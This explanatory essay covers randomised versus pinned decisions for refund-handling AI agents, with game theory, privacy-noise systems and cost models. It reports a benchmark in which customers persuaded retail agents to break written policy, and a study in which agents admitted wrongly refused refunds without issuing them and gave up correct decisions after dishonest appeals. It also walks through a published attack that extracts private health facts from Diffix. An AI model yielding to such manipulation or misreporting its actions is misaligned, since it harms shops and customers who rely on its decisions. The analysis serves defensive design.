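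### Why a short key is enough in practice

An opponent can't carry out this strategy in a reasonable time. Budinich and Fortnow note that finding the majority move exactly requires solving counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They therefore also consider players whose computing time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds.

Such a player can use a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast test can distinguish from real coin tosses. This protects him against any fast opponent. Suppose a fast opponent could win noticeably more than he loses against the generator. Anyone could then test whether an unknown sequence came from the generator by having him play against it, since he would win each round only half the time against real tosses. No fast test can tell the two apart, so no such opponent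 exists.

A pseudorandom function likewise lets a refund agent's software compute the random-looking number for order 48213 without computing the numbers for all earlier orders.

The seed can be much shorter than the game. For n rounds, nᵈ bits are enough for any d above zero, provided n is large enough. With d at 1/2, that would be 1,000 bits for a million rounds. The theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be, so a shop can't use it to choose a key length. Engineers base that choice on the best known attacks, and usually use at least 128 bits.

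The result also depends on the unproven assumption that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Budinich and Fortnow show that without them, players with so few random bits can't reach even an approximate equilibrium. A shop needn't worry much about this for its claim checks, since much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

### From matching pennies to other games

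*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) extends the result to all two-player zero-sum games. It measures randomness by *entropy*, which counts a fair coin toss as one bit and a lopsided one as less. If equilibrium play needs at least b bits in one round, it needs at least n × b bits over n rounds.

In the first claim-checking example, the shop checked the 300-dollar claims with probability 3/4 and the 100-dollar claims otherwise. Each draw has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so 1,000 draws need 811 bits, far more than a 128-bit key provides. An exploiter with unlimited computing power could therefore keep the shop's average loss above 75 dollars per false claim, but the proof establishes only that his extra gain is above zero. The exact figure of g per round applies only to matching pennies.

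Even there, g is only a minimum for what the opponent can win. Hubáček and colleagues prove that this minimum holds against any player with too little entropy, including one who tosses a biased coin. A hundred tosses of a 60:40 coin contain about 97 bits of entropy, which guarantees the opponent only about 0.03 a round, but the opponent can win 0.2 a round on average by always betting on the likelier side.

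They also show that if one-way functions didn't exist, a fast opponent could learn the player's secret from the player's moves. This holds in any zero-sum game where no fixed action is always at least as good as the others, if the number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof gives the opponent only a small gain, and Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether a large one is possible.

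Players whose interests partly coincide may need very little randomness. In one of the paper's examples, two players earn 3 each in every round in which both cooperate. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 6 in that round, but the partner can then hold him to −3 in every later round. However long the game lasts, the two can cooperate without randomness until the last round, when there is no later punishment to fear, and then toss one coin each to decide their final moves. A shop's dealings with a regular customer may resemble this game, but a fraudster who opens a new account for each claim has no future dealings to lose.

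### Drawing once when the player forgets

The trader in this example quotes a single price at which he will buy or sell a share. He tosses a coin to choose between 99 and 101 dollars. Elsewhere, people can buy the share only at 102 dollars and sell it only at 98.

If he tosses the coin once a day and keeps to the result, nobody can make a guaranteed profit from him. Someone who buys from him at 99 can sell elsewhere only at 98. But if he forgets his earlier quotes and tosses again for every enquiry, an exploiter can keep asking until the quote is 99 and buy, then keep asking until it is 101 and sell the share back. The exploiter makes 2 dollars a share after an average of four enquiries, without needing to know what the share is worth.

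A trader with a good memory could toss the coin at the first enquiry and repeat that quote for the rest of the day, with the same results as if he had made the draw before opening. More generally, Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player who remembers everything he has seen and done can replace a single draw of a complete plan with separate draws at each decision, or the reverse, without changing the probability of any outcome, whatever the other players do. He needs to remember his earlier actions because the separate draws may depend on them.

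Many language-model agents start each chat with no record of the others, like the forgetful trader. A keyed draw still lets them answer consistently, because the software can recompute the first answer without having stored it.

Forgetting can also make fresh draws better than keeping one. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1997 with the example of an absent-minded driver. His road home has two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit earns him 0, taking the second earns him 4, and driving past both earns him 1.

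If the driver draws his plan once before leaving, he can choose only between "exit" and "drive on". The first plan takes him off at the first exit and earns 0, and the second earns 1, so no way of choosing between them can average more than 1.

Suppose instead that he makes a fresh draw at each exit and drives on with probability p. He reaches 4 by driving on once and then leaving, and 1 by driving on twice, so he earns on average

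4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Fresh draws help him because the best route requires different actions at two places that he can't tell apart, and a single draw makes him take the same action at both.

A refund agent has the driver's problem if its software treats different cases as one situation. If the software fed only "lamp, 100 dollars" into the keyed draw, the agent would check every claim for a 100-dollar lamp, or none, until the key changed. Adding the order number solves this by giving each order its own draw, but the driver has no such number to use.

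### Stored noise in web browsers

Researchers who publish statistics about people have faced the same choice between making a new draw each time and reusing an earlier one. They add random errors, or *noise*, to answers so that nobody can work out facts about any one person. If the noise is new each time, someone can ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers to remove it.

RAPPOR, a system that Google researchers published in 2014 for collecting statistics from web browsers, combines a random draw that is kept with a fresh draw for each report. In a simplified version with invented odds, a browser reports whether its user has visited a certain site. It tosses a coin once and stores the true answer if the coin lands heads, or a random "yes" or "no" if it lands tails. The stored answer is therefore true with probability 3/4. Each time the server asks, the browser reports the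 stored answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4.

Somebody who collects a thousand reports can work out the stored answer, but cannot tell from any number of reports whether that answer is false. The fresh noise in each report stops a company from recognising a browser by its set of answers, which would otherwise be the same every time.

A shop would gain little by copying the second layer, and would do better to make a keyed draw for each order. Suppose it makes one keyed draw per customer per month, as before, and also checks 5% of the remaining claims by fresh draws. A cheat who has found that he is in the unchecked group still makes an average of 100 − 500 × 0.05 = 75 dollars per false claim. The shop would have to check 20% of these claims by fresh draws to deter him, and then it wouldn't need the monthly draw.

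### Diffix and noise tied to the question

Diffix, a system from the company Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, comes closer to a keyed draw. It lets analysts ask a database as many questions as they like and adds noise to the answers that depends on the question and a secret value. *Diffix-Birch* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2018) explains why exact answers are dangerous even when a database refuses questions about very small groups. If a computer science department has 34 members and 33 are men, an analyst can work out the only woman's salary by asking for the total salary of all the members and subtracting the total for the men.

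Dorothy Denning and her colleagues had earlier proposed computing the noise from the question itself, so that the same question would always get the same noise. They recognised that an analyst could reduce the noise by adding conditions such as "age below 1,000", which change the noise but not the true answer, and averaging the answers to many such versions.

Diffix therefore computes a separate piece of noise for each condition. An analyst might ask how many computer scientists are 20 and how many are not, add the answers, and then do the same for 21, 22 and so on. Each sum has the same true total but different noise for the age conditions. The noise for "computer science" is the same in every question, so the analyst can't average it away.

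That alone wouldn't protect the woman in the department. An analyst could ask how many members earn each salary, first for everyone and then only for the men. Noise would make the two answers differ by the same amount at every salary except hers, where the first count would also include her. Diffix therefore adds a second piece of noise for each condition, computed partly from the list of people the question covers. The differences then vary from one salary to the next, but the noise also depends on private facts.

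### The attack on Diffix

Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, used this dependence to learn those facts. Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old from his postcode in a database of adults, and wants to know whether Bob has HIV. He asks two questions:

- How many people in this postcode don't have HIV?
- How many people in this postcode don't have HIV and aren't 37?

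If Bob has HIV, neither question includes him, so both cover the same people. If he doesn't, only the first includes him. The noise hides a difference of one person, so the attacker adds a condition that excludes nobody, such as "not aged 15", to both questions. If the two groups are the same, the condition adds the same noise to both answers, and the gap between them stays the same. If the groups differ, the condition adds different noise to each answer, and the gap changes. The attacker tries several such conditions and checks whether the gap changes.

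Gadotti and colleagues tested the attack with ten such conditions on 1,000 randomly chosen people from each of four datasets. The attack first selects people it is likely to work on and skips the rest.

| Data | Facts the attacker knew about each person | Correct, among people judged vulnerable | Correct, among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, 30,162 records | 10 | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| Credit card applications, 690 records | 15 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
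| US census, 199,523 records | 40 | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| Simulated phone records, 2 million | 6 | 91.3% | 91.3% |

The attack needed a median of 304 questions per person. A version that used at most 32 questions per person targeted 55.4% of people and was right 91.7% of the time, so a limit on questions would have to be very strict to help. The attack did equally well when the researchers replaced the private facts in one census dataset with random ones, so its success didn't come from guessing those facts from the person's other details.

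Gadotti and colleagues ran these tests on their own version of Diffix, built from its published description. Diffix's designers had responded to the group's earlier attack by saying that databases rarely met its conditions. Their objection had some merit, since that attack was right only 64 to 69% of the time on the same four datasets. The newer attack needs weaker conditions and includes a way to check whether they hold.

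Diffix could try to remove conditions that change nothing, but Gadotti and colleagues point out that this is slow and can itself reveal information. If the system always ignored "not aged 15", an analyst would learn that nobody in the database is 15.

### Deciding when two requests are the same

The designers later chose a different remedy: giving analysts fewer ways to query the data. In *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022), the analyst can only count people grouped by chosen columns, such as age and gender. The noise stays the same if the analyst lists the columns in a different order or rounds whole numbers to the nearest whole number.

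An analyst can still ask some questions in several equivalent ways. If a column contains only "Married", "Single" and "Divorced", grouping people by the first letter, the first two or the first three gives the same groups each time with different noise. Francis and colleagues estimate that about 25 such variations would remove one layer of noise with 99% precision. Elm has a second layer, computed from the people in each group, which stays the same because each variation groups the same people together. The designers' experience therefore favours tying a draw to the underlying facts rather than to how someone describes them.

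They also faced the shop's problem with changing keys. If Elm keeps its secret value when the data change, the analyst can tell from a new answer to an old question that something has changed. If it replaces the secret value, he can average the old and new answers about people whose data stayed the same. A shop would have the first problem if it included a private suspicion score in the situation, because a customer whose order went from unchecked to checked could infer that his score had changed.

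If the shop defines situations so narrowly that it treats one case as several, the customer gets extra draws. For example, if the definition included the reason for the claim, the customer could say that the lamp was broken, missing or the wrong colour, and at least one of the three claims would escape a check 99.2% of the time. If the shop defines situations so broadly that it treats several cases as one, as with the monthly draw for each customer, he can learn from one observation what will happen in all of them.

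A pseudorandom function gives unrelated outputs for "48213" and "048213", so the software should look up the order and use the number stored in the shop's records rather than the one the customer typed. It shouldn't use a language model's summary of the complaint, since rewording the complaint could change the summary and so the draw.

A cheat can also exploit a check rate that depends on the size of the claim. A shop might check 20% of 100-dollar claims and 43% of 300-dollar claims by comparing the same keyed number with two different limits. A cheat whose 300-dollar claim is flagged could then withdraw it, ask for 100 dollars instead, and escape the check 53% of the time. The shop can prevent this with the earlier rule that any later claim on a flagged order goes to the same check.

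Refund claims are an easy case because each one belongs to an order. An agent that decides which questions to answer, or which strangers to trust, may have no such record. It then has to judge from the text whether two requests are the same, and an exploiter can write as many versions as he likes.

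## Working out which failure costs less

If an exploiter can't get a new answer by repeating his request, he can still try a different request. How much pinning saves the shop therefore depends on how many different requests would suit him, and on how long a wrong answer lasts after he finds it. The shop can compare the two defences with a short calculation. (The cost model below is original arithmetic for the refund agent and doesn't come from a published study. Its figures are invented except where the text names a source.)

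### A cost model for undeserved refunds

The model has five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the agent wrongly pays an undeserved claim | 1% |
| V | Shop's loss each time this happens | 100 dollars |
| T | Number of tries the exploiter makes | 1,000 |
| n | Number of distinct situations that would serve him equally well | 20 |
| R | Number of times he can use a wrong answer before the shop repairs it | 5 |

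With fresh draws, each try costs the shop pV on average, so it loses pTV = 0.01 × 1,000 × 100 = 1,000 dollars.

With pinned answers, an average of np of the exploiter's situations have a wrong answer, and each of those pays him R times. The shop loses npRV = 20 × 0.01 × 5 × 100 = 100 dollars on average. The exploiter has seen every answer after 20 different claims, and he can't do much with his other tries.

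Pinning is cheaper whenever nR is less than T, provided the exploiter has enough tries to go through all n situations. In the example, nR is 100 and T is 1,000. The condition doesn't include the error rate or the size of the refund, so a shop that is unsure of its error rate can still choose.

This is useful because the true rate may be far above 1%. In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers tried to talk retail agents into breaking a written policy, and kept changing their approach when an agent refused. The agents failed in 28 to 48% of conversations, depending on the model. Some of these failures were permitted requests that an agent didn't complete, so the rate of forbidden actions was lower. At p = 28%, the shop in the example would lose 28,000 dollars with fresh draws and 2,800 with pinned answers, which is still a ratio of ten to one.

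The averages don't show the difference in risk. With 20 pinned answers, there is an 82% chance that none is wrong and the shop loses nothing. Otherwise, it loses at least 500 dollars.

### When the exploiter can't run out of situations

Suppose the exploiter can invent new situations for as long as he likes. He needs 1/p tries on average to find a wrong pinned answer. The last of these tries already pays him, and he can then use the same answer R − 1 more times. His successes per try are therefore

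R/(1/p + R − 1)

At p = 1% and R = 5, this is 5/104, or about 4.8%, compared with 1% for fresh draws. Pinning now causes greater losses because it lets the exploiter reuse each mistake he finds.

The next table gives the shop's average loss over 1,000 tries.

| Situations that serve him | Pinned answers | Fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | about 4,800 | 1,000 |

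If the shop could repair every mistake after a single use, R would be 1 and the formula would give p, the same as for fresh draws, so pinning would never be the worse choice. Storing answers under the order number comes close to this, though an exploiter may still have many orders to try.

If an exploiter has a copy of the agent to search and unlimited situations, nearly all of his 1,000 claims will pay out, costing the shop almost 100,000 dollars. With only 20 situations, the copy saves him time but doesn't earn him more, since he could have found the same mistakes by filing claims.

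Of the five numbers, n is the hardest to estimate. If the decision depends on facts in the shop's records, staff can count the situations open to one customer. If the decision depends on a story the customer writes, treating n as unlimited is safer.

### Exploits that need to succeed only once

Some mistakes do all their damage the first time. If an agent can send out the shop's customer list, for example, the exploiter only needs to get it once. The chance of at least one success is then what matters, and R doesn't affect it.

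If the agent draws a fresh answer each time and errs 1% of the time, the formula for repeated attempts makes an exploiter almost certain to succeed within 1,000 tries. If the agent's answer to each situation is fixed, the same formula applies to the number of different situations instead of the number of tries. The exploiter's chance of success is then 1% with one situation, 18% with 20 and 63% with 100.

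Pinning is at least as safe as fresh draws here. Each of the exploiter's tries either repeats an old situation, which doesn't help him, or opens a new one with the usual 1% chance of a wrong answer. But pinning gives little protection if the error rate is high. At 28%, the chance that at least one of 20 pinned answers is wrong is 99.9%. An agent that errs so often shouldn't have access to the customer list.

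### What a try costs

An exploiter with 10 dollars could make 1,000 tries at one cent each. If the price fell by half, he could make 2,000, and the shop's loss from fresh draws would double. Its loss from pinned answers would stay at 100 dollars if he had only 20 situations to test, because he could already afford to test them all. Cheaper tries therefore strengthen the case for pinning when situations are limited.

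The amount that matters is what the exploiter has to spend, which can be much less than the shop pays to run its model. Shops usually let customers write to them for free, so he probably needs mainly accounts, orders and time. Software can save him much of the time. *Refunded but Rewarded* (2026), a paper on cashback fraud, considers scripts that generate hundreds of refund requests an hour.

A fee for each claim would stop some exploiters, but it has to be higher if answers are pinned. A try is worth 1 dollar to an exploiter with fresh draws, but about 4.81 dollars with pinned answers and R = 5, because one discovery pays five times. A fee of 2 dollars would keep him away from the randomised agent but not from the pinned one.

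### How long a repair takes

The example assumed that the shop repairs a mistake after five uses. Records from software security suggest this is optimistic. Zafran's *Patches take weeks exploits take hours*, a security company's summary of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, gives a median of 43 days for organisations to fully repair software flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 days a year earlier. Mitchell (2026), in *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply*, reports a median of nine days, but this counts from when an organisation detects the flaw on its systems to when it closes it. According to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, organisations repaired 88% of 52 prominent flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them.

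These figures describe flaws in ordinary software, often spread over thousands of computers. A shop might correct a stored answer within minutes of noticing the problem, but noticing can take months, as it did at Timber Hill.

Suppose an exploiter files one claim an hour for a year, which makes 8,760 tries, and has 20 situations to choose from.

| When the shop stops a wrong answer | R | Loss with pinned answers | Loss with fresh draws |
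|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 payments | 5 | 100 | 8,760 |
| After 9 days | 216 | 4,320 | 8,760 |
| After 43 days | 1,032 | 20,640 | 8,760 |

A faster script would raise both defences' losses in the last two rows by the same proportion, so it wouldn't change which defence leads to smaller losses. If the exploiter is active for D days and each repair takes d days, the condition nR < T becomes n < D/d. Over a year, pinning leads to smaller losses with up to 8 situations if each repair takes 43 days, and with up to 40 if each takes 9 days.

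The first row of the table shows a better way to limit the damage: the shop's software can count similar payments and, once the count reaches five, send the next claim of that kind to staff. This stops the loss before anybody understands the mistake. It also stops honest customers with the same problem from getting an automatic refund, so the limit should be high enough that ordinary claims don't reach it every day.

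The comparison so far is unfair to the randomised agent, because only the pinned agent gets repaired. Suppose staff also take over any situation in which the randomised agent has wrongly paid five times. The exploiter can then collect at most 20 × 5 = 100 refunds, or 10,000 dollars, but he needs about 10,000 tries. With 1,000 tries, he still takes about 1,000 dollars from the shop. Pinning costs the shop only 100 dollars on average, even against an exploiter with unlimited patience, because the pinned agent wrongly pays in just one situation in a hundred.

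The gap is smaller if one repair fixes all 20 situations at once. The patient exploiter then takes 500 dollars from the randomised agent and an average of 91 dollars from the pinned one, because he has an 18% chance of finding a wrong answer to use against the pinned agent.

### When no fixed answer is safe

For claim checks, the shop has to compare what a cheat pays once to learn a fixed pattern with what he pays for each random draw he abandons. Suppose the shop always checks the same fifth of claims, and a cheat pays 50 dollars to find out which ones. He then files ten false claims for 100 dollars each that he knows the shop won't check, and makes 10 × 100 − 50 = 950 dollars.

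If the shop instead checks 20% of claims at random and lets him withdraw the ones it flags, he abandons an average of one claim for every four refunds he gets, or 2.5 for every ten.

| Cost of each abandoned claim | Profit on ten refunds, random checks | Profit on ten refunds, fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 20 | 950 | 950 |
| 100 | 750 | 950 |
| 400 | 0 | 950 |

The table shows the cheat's profit because the shop pays out the same 1,000 dollars in every row where he has a reason to file. A charge that went to the shop, like the blind a poker player gives up by folding, would also directly reduce the shop's loss.

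In general, if learning the pattern costs K, an abandoned draw costs a, the shop checks with probability q and the cheat wants m refunds, the fixed pattern costs him more only if

K > m × a × q/(1 − q)

The right-hand side grows with every refund, while K doesn't. With 100 refunds instead of ten, random checks cost him more if an abandoned claim costs over 2 dollars. Randomising is therefore better against people who return often, as long as abandoning a claim costs them something.

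A field experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan shows how quickly people learn a fixed pattern. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, 2024) worked with the police there on a campaign against drunk driving. Some randomly chosen police stations always put their checkpoint on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others moved it among the three best roads on random days. The rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while the fixed ones had no significant effect. At the fixed checkpoints, the police also caught fewer drunk drivers per night as time went on.

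Banerjee and colleagues estimate that drivers learned very fast, but they argue that the police do better to stay at the worst spot if offenders learn slowly. In their simulations, the police would also have done better to concentrate on one road if drivers had understood from the start how long and how intense the campaign would be. The best plan would then have been a 20-day campaign with 90% of the checkpoints on the favourite road, mainly to show that the campaign had begun.

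The second experiment took place in Chile, which bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, varied the schedule on which inspectors visited street markets and sent people posing as shoppers to see who still sold hake. Predictable visits became less effective over time because vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. Frequent visits also worked less well than occasional ones. Vendors learned something from each visit about how inspectors searched, and many took the hake off display but still sold it to people who asked.

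A refund agent can have the same trouble even if its draws are perfectly random. A cheat can't predict which claims the shop will check, but learns from each request for a video what kind of evidence the shop accepts.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model also suggests that an inspector with very few visits to make should, in the long run, concentrate them on one market. If the refund shop can check only 5% of claims and spreads the checks evenly, they leave a cheat with 75 dollars per false claim and deter nobody. If it puts them all on one product group that accounts for a quarter of its claims, it can check 20% of that group and remove the profit there. This helps only if cheats can't easily switch to another product.

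### Mistakes that agents share

The model treats each of the exploiter's 20 situations as having a separate 1% chance of a wrong answer. In practice, one weakness can affect many of them. In the extreme case, either all 20 answers are right or all 20 are wrong. The shop's average loss from pinning is still 100 dollars, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing 10,000 dollars. If an exploit needs to succeed only once, this helps the shop, because the exploiter's chance falls from 18% to 1%.

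Shared mistakes are more dangerous when they extend across shops. Suppose 50 shops use the same agent with the same pinned answers, and each shop fixes a mistake only after it has been used there five times. An exploiter tests his 20 situations at one shop and uses whatever he finds at all 50, making 5,000 dollars on average in about 70 tries. If each shop had its own independent mistakes, he could make the same amount on average, but he would need about 1,040 tries because he would have to search every shop separately. Each try is worth about 72 dollars to him when the shops are identical and about 5 dollars when they are independent, so small fees or delays that would protect independent shops would not protect identical ones.

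The supplier can remove most of this danger by repairing the agent for every shop after the mistake has been exploited five times across all of them. The average combined loss for the 50 shops then falls back to 100 dollars. This works only if the shops report wrong payments quickly and the supplier notices that the reports describe the same mistake.

Copies of one model do tend to fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of forecasting agents built on the same model. With N agents and an average correlation of ρ, the usual estimate of how many independent forecasters they are worth is

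N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which gives about 1.4 for ten agents. A market of all ten was no more accurate than one agent alone.

Buying models from different suppliers does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

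*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such estimates can shrink to almost nothing if the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence. For instance, if some questions are harder than others, even unrelated models will often fail on the same ones. This objection matters for judging whether models are too alike, but an exploiter only needs to know whether a claim that worked at one shop will work at the next, whatever the reason.

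Economists also worry that shared algorithms can do harm even without exploiters. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each can use its own evaluators or a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list, whereas its own evaluators would have given it a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose the algorithm even though both would do better if neither used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the harm in a related hiring market and concludes that it doesn't seem grave. Neither result applies directly to refunds, because shops don't compete to refuse the same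 customer.

Shops can also share a model without sharing all its mistakes. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that running the same software everywhere is sensible if each copy is automatically made a little different. Giving each shop its own secret key does this for claim checks, because a keyed draw at one shop then reveals nothing about the draws at another. For refusals, each shop could draw its own seeds for a majority vote, though this wouldn't help with claims that the model usually gets wrong.

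### What honest customers lose

The cost model counts only money that goes to exploiters, but honest customers also have an interest in getting the same answer as anyone else with the same broken lamp. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust. They ran 15 models five times on each task in a set that included customer-service requests, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. If an agent succeeds in a share s of its runs, they score its consistency on that task as (2s − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and in the customer-service tasks wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation of the rules.

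*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that when there isn't enough of something for everyone with a claim to it, fairness often requires giving each of them a chance. A refund that the shop owes isn't scarce in this sense, and the shop should pay every customer it owes. The argument fits the claim checks better, because staff can't check everyone, and choosing whom to check by lottery spreads the nuisance among honest customers instead of always putting it on the same people.

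Pinning harms some honest customers too. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 1% of 10,000 genuine claims. With pinned answers, all 100 customers remain refused unless somebody reviews their cases. If the agent instead makes a fresh draw each time and all 100 ask again, on average only one will be refused a second time, though this only helps people who persist.

The agent probably shouldn't do the reviewing. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested whether agents would correct a wrong decision, such as a refused refund, when the user supplied valid evidence. Three of the four models almost never completed the correction, and the fourth did so in 11% of cases. Agents often admitted the mistake in the chat but didn't issue the refund. Some agents also began to give up a correct decision after a dishonest appeal.

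If staff review the appeals at 10 dollars each, the 100 honest ones cost 1,000 dollars, more than the 900 dollars that pinning saved in the first example, where the shop faced one exploiter with 1,000 tries. If the shop faces ten such exploiters with the same 20 situations and still stops each mistake after five uses in total, pinning saves 9,900 dollars, and the reviews are well worth paying for.
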